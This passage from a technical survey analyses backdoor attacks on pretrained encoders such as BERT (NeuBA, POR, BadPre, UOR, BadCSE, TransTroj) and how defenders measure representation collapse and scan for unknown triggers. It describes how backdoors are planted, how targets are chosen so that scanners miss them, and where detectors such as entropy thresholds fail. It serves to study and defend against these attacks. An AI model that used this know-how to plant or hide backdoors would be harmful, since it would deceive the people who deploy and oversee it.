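Results on two tasks don't fit a complete collapse. On QQP the F1 score was 61.7, while predicting the same label for every pair would score at most 54, so the model could still tell some duplicates from non-duplicates. On STS-B, where the model rates how similar two sentences are, its ratings with a trigger present had a correlation of 0.60 with human ratings, down from 0.88. Identical [CLS] vectors would have given every pair the same rating. But correlation ignores scale, so the vectors could still have collapsed severely, with the small remaining differences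 tracking meaning.

The single labels don't prove a collapse either. A trigger that moved all the vectors far into one label's region, without bringing them closer together, would produce the same numbers. The results also come from fine-tuned models, whose encoders differ from the ones a defender would scan before fine-tuning.

BadPre also damages tasks that read tokens other than [CLS]. The F1 score for named entity recognition fell from 88.0 to 40.9. BERT's masking recipe may be part of the reason. It leaves a tenth of the words chosen for prediction unchanged in the text, and the encoder can't tell these words from the rest. If BadPre kept this recipe, training on its random target words also directly affected the vectors of ordinary words, but not the vector of [CLS], which is never chosen for prediction.

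The attack is also less stable than the main results suggest. Halving α to 0.5 left accuracy on triggered SST-2 reviews at 91.7%, about what a model without a backdoor would score, while QNLI still fell to 50.7%. With α at 1 and four passes through the poisoned data instead of six, SST-2 stayed at 90.8%. Chen, Meng and colleagues attribute that last result to unstable fine-tuning. In the derivation, α does not affect the ideal solution because the two parts of the loss apply to different texts. The attack's strong dependence on α therefore suggests that training had not come close to that solution, and a defender should expect BadPre encoders to vary a good deal in how far they collapse.

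### Learned targets and real ones

Later attacks return to the vector that users read, but without a hand-designed target. In UOR (Du and colleagues), the encoder learns the targets during training. BadCSE, from *Apple of Sodom* (Chen, Xin and colleagues, 2022), uses the vector of a real sentence as its target. TransTroj, from *Model Supply Chain Poisoning* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), was built for image encoders and uses the average vector of a few real images. The table compares them with the earlier attacks.

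| Attack | What a triggered input must match | Does a low loss force the user's vector to collapse? | Where the triggered vectors end up |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuBA, POR, BToP | a vector the attacker designed | yes | at a made-up point, usually unlike any text's |
| BadPre, random words | a word distribution that ignores the text | no, it acts only on word predictions | not measured |
| BadPre, antonyms | the opposite of the correct word | no | not measured |
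| UOR | other texts with the same trigger | yes | away from ordinary texts |
| BadCSE, targeted | one real sentence | yes, in direction | among ordinary texts |
| BadCSE, non-targeted | the negative of its own clean vector | no | opposite its own clean vector |
| TransTroj (images) | the average of a few real images | yes | among ordinary images |

### UOR: collapse as the training goal

With NeuBA and POR, the texts end up together because they share a destination. UOR trains them towards each other. For *n* triggers, Du and colleagues make *n* copies of the training texts, one per trigger, and treat these and the clean texts as *n* + 1 groups. For a text *i* with output vector *zᵢ*, the loss averages

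−log [ exp(*zᵢ* · *zₚ* / τ) / Σ*ₐ* exp(*zᵢ* · *zₐ* / τ) ]

over all texts *p* from the same group, while *a* runs over every other text in the batch. The constant τ, here 0.5, sets how sharply the loss reacts to differences in similarity. The loss falls when texts in a group have similar vectors and when those from different groups don't. At its minimum each trigger has a single point, so collapse is built in.

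The loss fixes only how the points lie relative to each other. If all vectors have the same length, *n* + 1 points are spread most evenly when the cosine between any two is −1/*n*. With three triggers, the cosine is −1/3 and the points are at the corners of a regular tetrahedron, so no two are opposite. As in POR, a second loss keeps the vectors of clean texts close to those of a frozen clean encoder. This prevents the clean texts from all moving to one corner, but the first loss still pulls them together and may leave them slightly less spread out than before.

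The clean texts are one of the groups, so the loss also pushes every trigger's point away from them. UOR's targets should therefore be outliers, but a defender can't recognise them by a pattern such as a row of ones.

Du and colleagues plotted the output vectors of 1,000 texts in two dimensions. In the backdoored BERT, the triggered texts formed a separate cluster for each trigger. This plot is the most direct evidence that UOR collapses its outputs, but reducing 768 dimensions to two can make clusters look tighter than they are.

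They also report an "aggregation score", the average success rate of the triggers after fine-tuning. This score is a poor substitute for measuring the vectors. A clean BERT scored 76% on a hate-speech dataset because it misclassified many hateful texts even without a backdoor.

UOR's advantage is that it reaches more labels. On DBpedia, which has 14 topics, Du and colleagues gave each attack 15 triggers, took the best success rate for each label, and averaged these rates over all labels. POR's better layout scored 34%, UOR 53%, and UOR with a search for better trigger words 75%. On a two-label Twitter dataset, UOR without the search still missed one label entirely.

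In these experiments, a trigger on its own sometimes produced a vector in a different region than it did inside a text. A defender who tests a suspected trigger word by itself may therefore be looking in the wrong region.

### Real sentences as targets

BadCSE attacks encoders used to compare the meanings of sentences. The attacker takes a public BERT and improves it with contrastive training on pairs of related sentences, which gives users a good reason to download it. The attacker also inserts a trigger into a tenth of the training sentences and pairs each of these with a fixed target sentence instead of a related one. Chen, Xin and colleagues used an enthusiastic line about a documentary as the target.

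The vector of every triggered text then moves towards that of the target sentence, so collapse follows as surely as in POR. This contrastive training compares vectors by cosine similarity, which ignores length, so the triggered vectors must point in the same direction but may differ in length. Because the target is the output for an ordinary English sentence, its position should not look unusual. A scanner that flags unusual vectors is therefore unlikely to detect the attack, but one that checks whether many texts share a vector still could.

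This gives the attacker less control, because the encoder's later user decides which label the documentary line falls under, and how firmly. Chen, Xin and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the frozen vectors and found that the attack's success ranged from 57% to 100%, depending on the target sentence. Success was lowest for sentences close to a classifier's decision boundary, as the margin condition for linear heads predicts.

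BadCSE also has a non-targeted version, which shows that an attack can work without any collapse. It trains each triggered text towards −*z*, where *z* is the vector of the same text without the trigger. For two texts with clean vectors *a* and *b*,

‖(−*a*) − (−*b*)‖ = ‖*a* − *b*‖,

so the triggered vectors are exactly as spread out as the clean ones. The shift, meanwhile, is 2‖*z*‖, the largest possible for a vector that keeps its length.

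The measurements come close to this ideal. Chen, Xin and colleagues used a benchmark of sentence pairs with human similarity ratings and put the trigger into one sentence of each pair. The rank correlation between the model's ratings and the human ones was 0.86 for a clean encoder and −0.82 for the backdoored one. The order of the pairs had almost reversed, so the triggered vectors still carried nearly all the information about what the sentences meant. Classifiers on top of the encoder failed anyway, and accuracy on triggered SST-2 reviews fell to about 28%. Predicting the same label for every review would have given about 50%, because SST-2 has about as many negative reviews as positive ones.

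### Averages of real images

In TransTroj, the attackers download about ten pictures of a class, such as sunflowers, and average their vectors. They then optimise a faint pattern over the whole image so that the clean encoder gives images carrying it vectors similar to this average. Finally, they use 50,000 unlabelled images to train the encoder to bring those vectors closer to the average, while keeping its outputs on clean images close to the original encoder's.

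Triggered images again collapse by design, because they all share one target. The target lies in the middle of a natural cluster, which makes it very hard to notice. On the image encoder ViT, Wang and colleagues report success rates above 99% on six tasks after fine-tuning, compared with 56% to 82% for NeuBA.

The attack affects a downstream task only if the task includes the chosen class. Wang and colleagues call it task-agnostic, but a backdoor aimed at sunflowers would not work on a classifier of road signs. The first step would also need to change for text, because an attacker can adjust pixels gradually but must choose whole tokens. UOR's search for trigger words is a rough equivalent of that step.

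That first step also makes detection harder for defenders, because it gathers images near a common point before anyone has changed the encoder's weights. If something similar is possible with text, a trigger search on a clean encoder could find inputs that move the representations of different texts close together, and that closeness alone would not show that someone had tampered with the model.

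## Defining and measuring representation collapse

If some inputs can make a clean encoder's outputs close together, closeness alone can't define collapse. The definition also needs to compare how close the outputs are when the suspected trigger is inserted with how close they are for the same texts unmodified, and for the same texts with an ordinary word inserted instead.

### Shift, collapse and separation

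Take a pool of generic texts and let *f*(*x*) be the encoder's output vector for a text *x*, usually the [CLS] vector. Insert one string *s* into every text. If *m*₀ is the average output vector before the insertion and *mₛ* the average after it, the variance before and after is

*V*₀ = mean of ‖*f*(*x*) − *m*₀‖²

*Vₛ* = mean of ‖*f*(*x* ⊕ *s*) − *mₛ*‖².

The encoder's representations collapse under *s* if *Vₛ*/*V*₀ is close to 0 while *V_w*/*V*₀ stays close to 1 for ordinary strings *w*. Each *w* must be as long as *s* and be inserted in the same places the same number of times.

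The shift is the mean of ‖*f*(*x* ⊕ *s*) − *f*(*x*)‖², which measures how far inserting *s* moves the texts' representations on average. Separation is the distance ‖*mₛ* − *m_t*‖ between the points to which two triggers, *s* and *t*, move the representations. Shift, collapse and separation are easy to confuse because a POR backdoor with several triggers produces all three together.

An encoder's outputs can shift a long way without collapsing. The non-targeted version of BadCSE sends each vector to its opposite and leaves the vectors as spread out as before. Wei and colleagues found that when they optimised an insertion to push a clean encoder's outputs away from their normal values, the outputs sometimes moved a long way but still differed from text to text as much as before.

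Collapse, on the other hand, always brings some shift. If every triggered text lands exactly at a target *v*, then

mean of ‖*v* − *f*(*x*)‖² = *V*₀ + ‖*m*₀ − *v*‖².

The shift is therefore at least as large as the variance of the clean texts' representations. An attacker can keep the shift near that minimum by putting *v* in the middle of those representations, but can't remove it.

Separation depends on the attacker's choice of targets, and an encoder with a single trigger has none. *Patronus* includes an experiment that suggests attackers can do without it. Its developers planted POR backdoors in BERT-base with an extra training penalty against shift, against collapse or against separation, and then fine-tuned the encoders on four tasks. The attack success rate stayed high only with the penalty against separation. (With NeuBA, all three penalties ruined the attack.)

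Separation can also disappear for other reasons. In *Backdoor Collapse*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025) studied Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a text-generating model, with a backdoor that responds to "Current year: 2024". They planted two more backdoors with triggers they chose. In a plot of the last layer's vectors, texts with the old trigger gathered close to texts with the new ones. They attribute this to the new backdoors overwriting the old one's answer, so that all three triggers lead to similar output. They found no such pattern in a middle layer. The "collapse" in their title refers to the removal of the backdoors and is unrelated to variance.

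### Two observations about a backdoored BERT

The shift and the collapse correspond to two observations on which Wei and colleagues built their scanner. They write dis(*a*, *b*) for the distance between the output vectors of the texts *a* and *b*. Observation I is that, for any clean sentence *x*, trigger *t* and ordinary words *wᵢ* and *wⱼ*,

dis(*x* ⊕ *wᵢ*, *x* ⊕ *t*) ≫ dis(*x* ⊕ *wᵢ*, *x* ⊕ *wⱼ*).

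To show this, they planted a POR backdoor in BERT-base and picked one random sentence from the SST-2 film reviews. They made copies of the sentence, inserting a trigger into some and one of 200 random ordinary words into each of the others. In a plot of the [CLS] vectors, the copies with triggers lay far from the others. The comparison is fair because every copy contains an inserted word, so any effect of insertion alone appears on both sides of the inequality.

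Observation II is that, for two clean sentences *xᵢ* and *xⱼ*,

dis(*xᵢ* ⊕ *t*, *xⱼ* ⊕ *t*) ≪ dis(*xᵢ*, *xⱼ*).

The evidence for Observation II is the experiment with 200 film-review sentences, in which the triggered copies gathered at one point. The inequality makes sense as a statement about averages. It can't hold for every pair, since two nearly identical sentences are close together already. For two texts drawn at random, the mean squared distance between their vectors is twice the variance, so on average Observation II amounts to *V_t* ≪ *V*₀.

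The plot for Observation II is weaker evidence than it looks. It reduces 768 dimensions to the two directions along which the 400 vectors vary most. The trigger moves 200 of those vectors a long way, so one of the two directions will mostly reflect that shift. The plot could therefore hide variation between triggered texts in the directions it drops.

Wei and colleagues addressed this by measuring distances between the full vectors, using more models and six text-classification datasets. For Observation I, they compared the distance between a triggered copy and an ordinary copy with the distance between two ordinary copies. For Observation II, they compared the distance between two texts before and after inserting the same trigger into both. They present the results as support for both observations.

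Observation II compares triggered texts with untouched ones and, unlike Observation I, has no control using texts with an ordinary word added. On its own, it therefore can't show that the trigger did anything a long enough piece of ordinary text wouldn't do, which is why the definition of collapse above includes *V_w*.

### What cosines from a clean and a backdoored BERT show

*Patronus* gives average cosine similarities for both kinds of encoder.

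| Encoder | Two clean texts | Two triggered texts | A clean and a triggered text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean BERT | 0.6383 | 0.6517 | 0.9714 |
| Backdoored BERT | 0.6876 | 0.9908 | 0.0844 |

These averages are enough to calculate the variance. Scale every output vector to length 1, and call the results *u*₁, …, *uₙ* and their mean *ū*. Because each *uᵢ* has length 1,

(1/*n*) Σ ‖*uᵢ* − *ū*‖² = 1 − ‖*ū*‖².

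The squared length of *ū* is the average of *uᵢ* · *uⱼ* over all pairs, and for unit vectors that product is the cosine. So if *c* is the mean cosine between different texts and *n* is large,

variance = 1 − *c*.

(For small *n*, the formula is exact if one divides the sum of squares by *n* − 1 instead of *n*.)

In the clean BERT, the trigger lowers the variance by 4%, from 0.3617 to 0.3483. In the backdoored BERT, it lowers the variance by a factor of 34, from 0.3124 to 0.0092. The square root of the variance gives the typical distance of a text from the average, measured in vector lengths. In the backdoored BERT, this distance falls from 0.56 to 0.10. Because some variation remains, a head whose boundary passes within about a tenth of a vector length of the cluster could still give some triggered texts different labels.

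Clean texts also have 14% less variance in the backdoored BERT than in the clean one, a difference far too small to serve as a warning.

*Patronus* doesn't specify how many pairs the table is based on or which trigger the texts contain, though its appendix describes accompanying plots of 1,000 randomly sampled texts. It also doesn't specify whether the last column compares a text with its own triggered copy or with a different text.

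The last column must compare each text with its own triggered copy, so it measures the shift. If it compared different texts, its average would be *ū*₀ · *ūₜ*, the dot product of the clean and triggered mean vectors. This can't exceed the product of the two vectors' lengths, which in the clean BERT is √(0.6383 × 0.6517) = 0.645, but the reported value is 0.9714.

The notation in *Patronus* can also mislead. Its list of symbols defines "dis" as the distance between vectors, but its inequalities match the findings only if a larger "dis" means that two vectors are more alike. Anyone who reads "dis" as a distance, as in the work of Wei and colleagues, will get every finding backwards.

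The variance formula also limits the values in the last column. If all triggered texts collapse to one direction *v*, the mean cosine between a text and its triggered copy is *ū*₀ · *v*, which is at most the length of *ū*₀, or √*c*. For the backdoored BERT this is √0.6876 = 0.83. The attacker's actual target gave 0.08, but a target in the direction of *ū*₀ would give 0.83 with an equally complete collapse. To confirm a suspected trigger, *Patronus* requires a cosine above 0.9 between triggered texts and one below 0.4 between a text and its triggered copy. Because the test requires a large shift as well as collapse, it would not confirm a trigger whose target lay in the direction of *ū*₀.

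Results for single triggers show that the collapse can be much tighter than 34-fold. *Patronus* lists them for a BERT with a POR backdoor and six short triggers, such as "dh" and "cy":

| Inserted token | Mean cosine *c* between two texts with the token | Variance, 1 − *c* | Cosine between a text and its copy with the token |
|---|---|---|---|
| "housemates" (not a trigger) | 0.7223 | 0.2777 | 0.9318 |
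| "xx" | 0.9992 | 0.0008 | 0.1741 |
| "dh" | 0.9998 | 0.0002 | −0.0266 |
| "ak" | 0.9999 | 0.0001 | −0.0041 |

The variances follow from the formula above. Even for "xx", whose representations are the least tightly clustered of the six triggers, the variance is more than 300 times smaller than for "housemates". Cosines this close to 1 are hard to compare. An increase from 0.9908 to 0.9992 looks tiny but corresponds to an elevenfold fall in variance, and four decimal places barely distinguish the most tightly clustered triggers. Reporting 1 − *c* makes these differences easier to see.

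The same source shows how close a clean encoder can come to collapse. An optimiser searched a clean BERT for the eight tokens that behaved most like triggers, and separately for eight whole words. When one of these was inserted into a set of texts, the mean cosine between the texts ranged from 0.67 to 0.74. The highest value, for "smashwords", corresponds to a variance of 0.26, which is about a quarter below the 0.36 of clean texts in the table above, if the two measurements are comparable. Since a clean BERT can show a fall of that size, a 34-fold fall seems to have a different cause.

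### What each statistic misses

The mean cosine is simple, but it is very sensitive to texts on which the trigger fails. Suppose that the trigger in the backdoored BERT worked on nine texts out of ten and left the tenth as it was. Then 81% of pairs would have a cosine near 0.99, 18% would pair a collapsed text with an ordinary one, at about 0.08, and 1% would pair two ordinary texts. The mean would be

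0.81 × 0.9908 + 0.18 × 0.0844 + 0.01 × 0.6876 = 0.82,

and the variance would fall less than twofold instead of 34-fold. This matters in practice because some triggers need several copies to work in a long text. The median cosine over all pairs is safer. It stays near 0.99 as long as the trigger works on more than about 71% of the texts, because then more than half of all pairs consist of two collapsed texts.

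Cosine similarity also ignores the length of the embeddings. BadCSE's targeted attack gives triggered texts embeddings with the same direction but not necessarily the same length, so by this measure they have collapsed completely. The differences in length don't affect the predictions of a linear head with no bias terms, because changing an embedding's length multiplies every label's score by the same positive number and doesn't change which label scores highest. They can affect the predictions of other heads.

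The variance ratio *Vₛ*/*V*₀, calculated on the unscaled vectors, depends on their length, so an insertion that halves every vector cuts the variance to a quarter without bringing any two texts closer in direction. Calculating the ratio both before and after scaling the vectors to length 1 reveals such cases. Like the mean cosine, the ratio is sensitive to a few texts whose vectors do not collapse.

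Wei and colleagues measure collapse with Shannon entropy. For a batch of 32 texts, they take the 32 values in one dimension of the output vector, treat them as a probability distribution, and calculate its entropy. They repeat this for each dimension. The entropy is highest when all 32 values are the same, so high entropy here means that the texts' representations have collapsed, although it usually indicates diversity.

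Some of the values are negative and can't be probabilities as they stand. Suppose that a softmax converts them, which the published formula doesn't spell out. The highest possible entropy is then ln 32 = 3.466, and when the values differ only a little,

entropy ≈ ln 32 − ½ · (variance of the 32 values).

The threshold of Wei and colleagues is 3.446, which is 0.020 below the maximum, so exceeding it requires an average variance per dimension of less than about 0.04. They remark that larger batches need a different threshold. This is because the maximum rises with batch size. For 64 texts, the maximum is ln 64, and the same variance gives 4.139.

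The entropy's weakness is that it depends on the size of the outputs. For vectors of equal length whose entries have a mean square of *r*², the variance per dimension is *r*²(1 − *c*), where *c* is the mean cosine. The entries of POR's target vectors are 1 or −1, so *r*² = 1, and meeting the threshold requires a mean cosine above 0.96. If the entries were typically about 0.5 in size, a mean cosine of 0.84 would be enough. An encoder whose entries were all smaller than about 0.2 would meet the threshold without any collapse. In their detection tests, Wei and colleagues adjusted the thresholds to each architecture and chose 3.449 for RoBERTa-base.

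Sign agreement takes less computation. To recognise triggered inputs in a running system, Wei and colleagues count the entries of an output vector that have the same sign as the corresponding entries of a known target vector, and flag the input if more than 80% agree. In most of their tests, triggered inputs agreed in more than 90% of entries and clean ones in fewer than 70%.

They calculate that a clean input would raise a false alarm with probability 1.1 × 10⁻⁶⁶ if each of 768 signs matched with probability 0.5. But the match probability is not always 0.5, and they found that it can reach 0.75 per entry if an attacker designs the target to match the usual signs of clean outputs. The false-alarm probability then rises to 5.2 × 10⁻⁴, a figure that still assumes the entries vary independently.

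Sign agreement can also compare the representations of two texts without a known target. If the entries are roughly normal with mean zero, vectors with cosine *c* agree in sign on a fraction 1 − arccos(*c*)/π of their entries. In the backdoored BERT this gives about 74% for two unrelated clean texts and 96% for two triggered ones, so agreement above 50% is not by itself evidence of collapse. Sign agreement also ignores the size of the entries and becomes unreliable where they are close to zero. This can happen when one text contains two triggers. Wei and colleagues found that the output is then a superposition of the two targets, so the sign is more or less arbitrary wherever a 1 and a −1 cancel.

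Effective rank measures the number of directions in which the vectors vary. Let λ₁, λ₂, … be the variances along the principal axes of the vectors, and *pₖ* the share of the total that λ*ₖ* makes up. Then

effective rank = exp( −Σ *pₖ* ln *pₖ* ).

The effective rank is 1 if all the variation lies along one line and *d* if it is spread evenly over *d* directions. Its drawback is that it depends only on each direction's share of the variation. If a trigger shrinks every difference between the texts' representations by the same factor, all the λ*ₖ* fall in proportion and the effective rank doesn't change. The effective rank could even rise as the representations collapse, if the leftover noise around a target fills more directions than the clean texts did.

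Some versions don't subtract the average vector, so a collapse to one point gives a rank near 1. But clean texts also share a large average vector, so their rank can be low too. For unit vectors, one such measure, 1/Σ*pₖ*², can't exceed 1/*c*². In the backdoored BERT, this limit is 2.1 for clean texts and 1.02 for triggered ones, and both look like a collapse when there are 768 possible dimensions.

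### Clean encoders that look collapsed

Clean texts can have high cosines with one another because many encoders are anisotropic, meaning that the vectors of unrelated texts point in broadly the same direction. For example, the mean cosine was 0.64 in the clean BERT, and *Patronus* reports 0.88 for clean texts in another test. *Sticking to the Mean* (2025), which studies text embedding models (encoders whose vectors are used to compare texts), reports an average similarity of about 0.8 between token embeddings in one such model.

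A few very large entries that hardly change from text to text are enough to make the cosine between unrelated texts high. If every vector has an entry of 10 in one position and the remaining entries form an unrelated vector of length 3, the cosine between any two texts is 100/109, or 0.92. The control is the same encoder's average cosine without the insertion. If clean pairs already average 0.88, an insertion that raises the average to 0.91 passes a cut-off of 0.9 but reduces the variance by only a quarter. Subtracting the average clean vector before comparing texts also removes most of the problem.

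Training a classifier also produces clusters, even without a backdoor. As training continues, the vectors of texts with the same label become nearly identical, while the average vectors for different labels move as far apart as possible. This is called neural collapse. *Patronus* plots something like its early stages in a BERT fine-tuned on SST-2, where positive and negative reviews formed two clusters. In the clean model, reviews containing the trigger fell into these clusters by sentiment, but in the backdoored model they formed a separate cluster.

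A defender can tell a well-trained classifier from a collapsed encoder by using a pool of texts with a balanced mix of labels. If the classifier's clusters are perfectly tight and their averages are evenly spread, the mean cosine over all pairs is 0 and the variance is 1, the highest that unit vectors allow. The effective rank is only 1 for two labels, however, so a defender who looked at rank alone would mistake the classifier for a collapsed encoder. With a pool of only positive reviews, the mean cosine would also suggest collapse, but it would be high even with nothing inserted, and the ratio *Vₛ*/*V*₀ would stay near 1.

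The ratio could flag a clean sentiment model as backdoored. Inserting "terrible" several times into film reviews might move all of them into the model's negative cluster, which would meet the definition of collapse because most other words have no such effect. The reviews' new location doesn't distinguish this case from a backdoor, because an attacker can also choose a target among ordinary texts, as BadCSE does. Synonyms are a better control, because "awful" and "dreadful" should have much the same effect as "terrible" in a clean model, whereas a planted trigger like "cf" has no synonyms.

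Dimensional collapse is a different problem that arises in self-supervised learning, where an encoder learns from unlabelled data, for instance by matching altered copies of the same input. The resulting vectors may occupy only a few of the available dimensions. If they spread evenly over 10 of 768 dimensions, their mean cosine similarity is 0 and their effective rank is 10, so different texts remain easy to tell apart within those dimensions. Dimensional collapse affects every input, whereas a backdoor acts only when the trigger is present. Measuring the rank and variance with and without the suspected trigger therefore distinguishes the two. Under dimensional collapse, the rank is low both times and the variance does not change.

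A long insertion can swamp a short sentence. The effect is easiest to calculate for encoders whose users average the token vectors. If a text has *m* tokens and the insertion has *k*, and the inserted tokens have the same vectors in every text, then the differences between texts shrink by a factor of *m*/(*m* + *k*), and

*Vₛ*/*V*₀ = ( *m* / (*m* + *k*) )².

Inserting one token into a 20-token sentence reduces the variance by 9%, and inserting three reduces it by 24%. An ordinary insertion would need about 97 tokens to match the 34-fold fall in the backdoored BERT, but only 15 in a three-token text. The formula doesn't apply exactly to the [CLS] vector, which isn't a plain average of the token vectors. But [CLS] attention is also divided among the tokens, so a long insertion takes a large share of it.

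This matters for backdoor tests because triggers are often inserted more than once. *Patronus*, for example, inserted each trigger at three random positions to plant its backdoors. The control is an ordinary string of the same length, inserted the same number of times in the same texts. Using longer texts also helps, since swamping fades as texts grow.

Some tokens have an unusually strong effect of this kind. *Sticking to the Mean* calls a token "sticky" if repeated copies of it, at the start, at the end or at random places, pull the similarity of any two sentences towards the average similarity between the model's token embeddings. The similarities then vary less from pair to pair, which could be mistaken for collapse. But vectors can all be equally similar to one another without being in the same position. If every pair of sentences had a cosine of 0.8, the variance of the vectors would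 be 0.2, about 20 times that of the triggered texts in the backdoored BERT. Comparison with a random string of equal length can't rule out a sticky token, because stickiness belongs to particular tokens, so the level of the cosine is a better guide here.

Results for rewritten texts are harder to interpret. *Patronus* compares clean texts with copies rewritten in the style of the Bible, a technique that some attackers use instead of a trigger word. The mean cosine was 0.88 between clean texts, 0.89 between texts with inserted trigger tokens, and 0.99 between rewritten ones, so the variance fell roughly tenfold after rewriting. *Patronus* treats this as a weakness of style-based attacks, since defenders could filter out such inputs. But the rewriting may simply have made the texts themselves more alike. Running the same rewritten texts through a trusted encoder would show whether the encoder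 or the rewriting is responsible.

Comparing a suspect encoder with a trusted one helps rule out most of these look-alikes. *Assimilation Matters* (2025), which studies backdoors in models that connect images with text, calls the trusted encoder an anchor model. The anchor is either the official release of CLIP, a well-known model of this kind, or an earlier member of the suspect's family, and the method assumes that it is clean. A backdoored model should deviate strongly from its anchor on triggered inputs. *Assimilation Matters* also finds backdoor-like features that arise naturally in benign models, but an anchor from the same family may well share them, so they are less likely to be mistaken for a backdoor. Someone who downloads an encoder with a new architecture from an unknown uploader has no such anchor, and can only compare how the encoder responds to the trigger with how it responds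 to ordinary words.

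## Finding the collapse when the trigger is unknown

A defender who has just downloaded an encoder has its weights and as much generic text as they like, but doesn't have a trigger, so they can't compare the encoder's response to a trigger with its response to ordinary words.

### Reading ordinary text

The cheapest test is to run a few thousand ordinary sentences through the encoder and measure how spread out their vectors are. It reveals little, because the attacker trained the encoder to behave normally on exactly this kind of input. For POR, one can put a bound on how little. Let δ be the root-mean-square distance between the vectors that the backdoored and the original encoder give the same sentences, and let *V*₀′ and *V*₀ be the variances of the two sets of vectors. Then

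|√*V*₀′ − √*V*₀| ≤ δ,

because subtracting the mean from a set of vectors never increases their root-mean-square length. POR's loss on clean text includes δ² up to a constant factor, so an attacker who trains that loss close to zero also brings the two variances together.

Measurements agree with this. Feng, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders*, compared a clean and a backdoored image encoder on 1,024 random pictures and reported the mean cosine between pictures:

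| Encoder | Untouched pictures | Pictures with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.2193 | 0.2922 |
| Backdoored | 0.2442 | 0.9904 |

On clean images, the backdoored encoder's variance (one minus the cosine) is 3% lower than the clean encoder's. On images with the trigger, it is 74 times lower. The backdoored BERT discussed earlier had 14% less variance on clean text than the clean one. Clean encoders differ from one another by much more than these gaps on clean inputs: the mean cosine was 0.22 for this image encoder and 0.64 for a clean BERT. Without the original encoder for comparison, a defender can't tell a gap of 3% or 14% from ordinary variation between encoders.

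NeuBA may be an exception. It preserves normal behaviour through masked-word training, which doesn't act directly on the [CLS] vector, and Wei and colleagues suspect that some clean sentences also set off its backdoors. Their evidence is indirect. On RTE, the small inference dataset, a prompt-tuned RoBERTa-base scored 70.2% on clean text with NeuBA, 75.5% with POR and 76.9% with no backdoor. For BERT-large the scores were 71.1%, 75.8% and 75.5%. NeuBA also lowered accuracy on restaurant ratings, but POR lowered it about as much for the RoBERTa models. The loss on RTE could also have occurred without any clean sentence landing on a target vector, if masked-word training left the [CLS] vector less informative.

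If the suspicion is right, a defender could find a NeuBA backdoor without inserting anything, by removing duplicates and boilerplate from a set of unrelated sentences and then searching for the tightest cluster of vectors. Sentences about different things would not ordinarily share a vector. The search is needed because the mean cosine could miss the backdoor. If 20 out of 2,000 sentences mapped to the same target vector, they would account for only 190 of the two million pairs, so the mean would hardly change.

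The same search would catch a trigger that occurred in the pool, but a trigger is unlikely to occur there. A word with a frequency of one in 10,000 appears about four times in 2,000 sentences of 20 words, and strings like "cf" are probably much rarer. Common words are harder to use as triggers. When Wei and colleagues tried to plant backdoors on single frequent words, training did not converge, so they had to combine the words into phrases.

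### Inserting every token

If the trigger won't turn up by itself, the defender can try every candidate. The lower-case version of BERT has 30,522 tokens in its vocabulary, and inserting each of them into 32 sentences takes

30,522 × 32 ≈ 977,000 passes

through the encoder. On a consumer graphics card, a prompt-tuned BERT-base took Wei and colleagues 8.4 seconds to run on 1,000 texts, one at a time. At that speed the scan would last about 2.3 hours, and batching the texts would shorten it a good deal. The defender then calculates *Vₛ*/*V*₀ for each token. A single-token trigger should be obvious, since the variance under POR's triggers was hundreds of times smaller than under an ordinary word.

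The cost rises steeply with longer strings. Trying every ordered pair of tokens takes

30,522² × 32 ≈ 3 × 10¹⁰ passes,

which is nearly eight years at the same speed, and every further token multiplies the cost by another 30,522.

Many one-word triggers consist of several tokens. BERT's tokenizer splits "cf" into two and "pulchritude" into four. Shen and colleagues found that the first fragment of a two-token trigger doesn't produce the target vector on its own. A scan of single tokens would therefore find nothing unusual in an encoder with such a trigger.

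Testing whole words is a partial solution. *Patronus* uses a list of 7,000 words, and inserting each of them into 32 sentences would take only 224,000 passes. But testing two-word phrases from the same list would take 1.6 billion, and an attacker can always use a name or an invented string that is not on any list.

The scan can miss a trigger that is on the list, for reasons that are easy to fix. Some triggers only work when a text contains several copies, so the defender should insert each candidate more than once. The attacker may also have targeted a vector other than [CLS]. The encoder outputs a vector for every token in the same pass, so checking the average of these vectors takes almost no extra computation, but checking [MASK] requires sentences that contain a [MASK] token. Enumerating tokens won't find a trigger that consists of a writing style, and a measure of collapse won't detect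 the non-targeted version of BadCSE, which leaves the vectors as spread out as before.

### Optimising an insertion

Wei and colleagues search for the trigger without a list of candidates. They insert seven vectors like those in the token embedding table and adjust them by gradient descent. For BERT-base, this means changing 7 × 768 = 5,376 numbers gradually instead of switching between words. They chose seven because most words consist of one to three tokens, so seven vectors can represent triggers of up to about three words.

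Each run of the search goes as follows:

1. Set the seven vectors to the embeddings of seven neighbouring entries in the vocabulary.
2. Take a batch of 32 generic sentences and insert the vectors into each at a random position.
3. Run the batch through the encoder, and run the same sentences without the insertion through a frozen copy.
4. Adjust the seven vectors to reduce the loss, leaving the encoder's weights alone, and go back to step 2.

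The loss is

−*D* − *H* − ½*P*.

*D* is the mean squared difference between the outputs with and without the insertion, and the loss falls as this difference grows. *H* is the entropy measure described earlier, averaged over the dimensions, and it rises as the texts' vectors come together. *P* discourages the search from repeating earlier finds. The loss doesn't specify a target vector, but the search can reach the attacker's vector because a trigger produces both a large shift and a collapse.

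For 32 texts, *H* can't exceed ln 32 = 3.466, the value it reaches in a complete collapse, when each text has a share of 1/32 in every dimension. Wei and colleagues accept a find only if *H* is above 3.446, so the insertion can fail on almost none of the texts. Suppose that a softmax turns the values into shares, and that half of the target's entries are 1 and half are −1. If the insertion fails on one text, whose entries have the same size but match the target's signs only half the time, *H* falls to about 3.41. The insertion would therefore have to work on all 32 texts.

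*H* starts not far below its threshold. If a clean encoder's entries are about 0.5 in size and the mean cosine is 0.64, *H* is already about 3.42 with nothing inserted. It can rise by only about 0.05 more, while *D* can rise by 1 or more, so *D* should dominate early in the search. Wei and colleagues did observe that the distance grows first and that the entropy rises mainly in the last two passes through the data. They therefore check only whether the outputs have moved far enough during the search, and apply the entropy threshold afterwards. The entropy check matters because some insertions move a clean encoder's outputs a long way without bringing them together.

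#### Avoiding repeat finds

Encoders usually carry several triggers, and the search tends to return to whichever target is easiest to reach. *P* is meant to prevent this. It is the mean squared difference between the current output and one found earlier. If the search has already found several, the published formula uses the largest difference.

This works well when the search has found only one vector. For target vectors with entries of 1 and −1, *P* is 0 at the vector already found, 2 at a target at right angles to it and 4 at its opposite. But once the search has found both *v* and −*v*, the term rewards repeats. Returning to *v* gives *P* = 4, because *v* is as far as possible from −*v*, while a new target at right angles to both gives only 2. Using the smallest difference instead of the largest would avoid the problem.

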